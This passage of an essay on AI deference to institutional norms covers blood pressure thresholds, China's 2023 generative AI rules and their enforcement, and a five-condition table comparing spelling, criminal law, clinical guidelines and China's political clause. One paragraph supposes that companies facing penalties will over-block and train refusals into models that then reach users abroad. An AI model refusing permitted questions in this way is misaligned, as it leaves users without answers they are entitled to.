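Territory explains much less of the difference between countries' blood pressure thresholds than of the difference between French terms in France and Quebec, because arteries work the same way in every country. Part of the difference in thresholds may come from values, such as how many people it is worth treating to prevent one stroke, and countries may reasonably disagree about that. Part may come from reading the evidence differently, in which case at least one reading is mistaken. A model should use the local threshold when it tells patients how their own doctors will classify them. If a patient asks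 whether to worry about 135/85, it should report both thresholds and explain why they differ, because quoting only the local one would present an open question as settled.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. Article 4 of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in an English translation from the American law firm Sidley, sets out the central requirement that services must "adhere to the core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules apply only to systems that a company offers to the public in China.

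The final Chinese rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The government dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and limited security reviews to services for the public. It also asked companies to take effective measures towards its goals rather than meet them in every case. This makes the rules more realistic about what software can do than Språkrådet's absolute requirement for spelling checkers.

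Companies have good reason to take the rules seriously. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua is the state news agency, and its figures come from the regulator. They don't show how much of the content was political. The campaign's listed targets are false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors, most of which democracies also regulate in some form.

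The regulator says that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots have tightened their review of training data and output. A draft safety standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also defines training data to include everything used directly as training input. Official control in China thus extends to how models are made, which Språkrådet can influence only by publishing test scores.

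The political clause is the only norm discussed here that someone can break just by arguing against it. A Norwegian can ask a chatbot for the best arguments against the council's latest reform, and the chatbot can give them in correct official spelling. A doctor can follow a guideline while publishing a trial that contradicts it. But a chatbot in China that made the best case for ending one-party rule would risk breaking the clause. The state wrote the clause, enforces it and benefits when chatbots don't make such arguments.

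The clause is also hard to check. The official list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including democracy, freedom and justice, so a developer can hardly work out from the words alone which answers to block. A company facing penalties will tend to block too much. If it trains the refusals into the model instead of filtering the Chinese service, they may also appear for users of the model in other countries, much as ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the personality they came from.

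O'Keefe and colleagues' argument does not support this clause, because their argument rests on the legitimacy of laws made in a republic. Their technical proposals would still work for it. An agent that can find, interpret and obey a law against fraud can do the same with a law against dissent, so the case for building such agents depends on who makes the law.

### Five conditions for deference

An institution has a better claim to a model's deference when its norm is public, checkable, revisable, open to challenge and limited in scope.

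| Condition | Official spelling | Criminal law in a democracy | Clinical guidelines | China's political clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes, in free dictionaries | yes, in statutes and judgments | mostly | the text is, but enforcement is visible only in part |
| Checkable | mostly by lookup | in clear cases; others need a court | against the text, yes; for a particular patient, only with judgement | poorly, because the terms are vague |
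| Revisable | yes, though slowly | by parliaments and courts | yes, as evidence changes | by the state alone |
| Open to challenge | yes, in consultations and public debate | in court, in the press and at elections | yes, through research and patients' refusals | hardly, because the clause restricts criticism |
| Limited in scope | to spelling and inflection in one written standard | to a territory, with overlaps | to a condition and a group of patients | to public services in China, but on almost any subject |

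Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a government can publish a cruel rule, word it precisely, revise it every year and confine it to one province. Openness to challenge matters most where a norm can be wrong, because it lets people find and correct the error. It matters less for spelling, because a council that ignored every complaint would still give writers a usable standard.

A model has the strongest grounds for deferring to official spelling. It can follow the dictionary where that norm applies and the writer hasn't asked for something else. It also has good grounds not to do what a democracy's criminal law forbids, but weaker grounds to do whatever a law commands. A medical guideline should be the starting point for advice, but it should give way to better evidence about the treatment and to the patient's decision about whether to have it.

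China's political clause legally binds companies that operate there, and they will obey it or leave the market, but it is not evidence that the permitted answers are true. A company that has to block a subject could at least let the chatbot tell users that the rules prevent it from answering, if the authorities allow that. Presenting the official view as the model's own conclusion would go beyond restricting speech and misrepresent the evidence.
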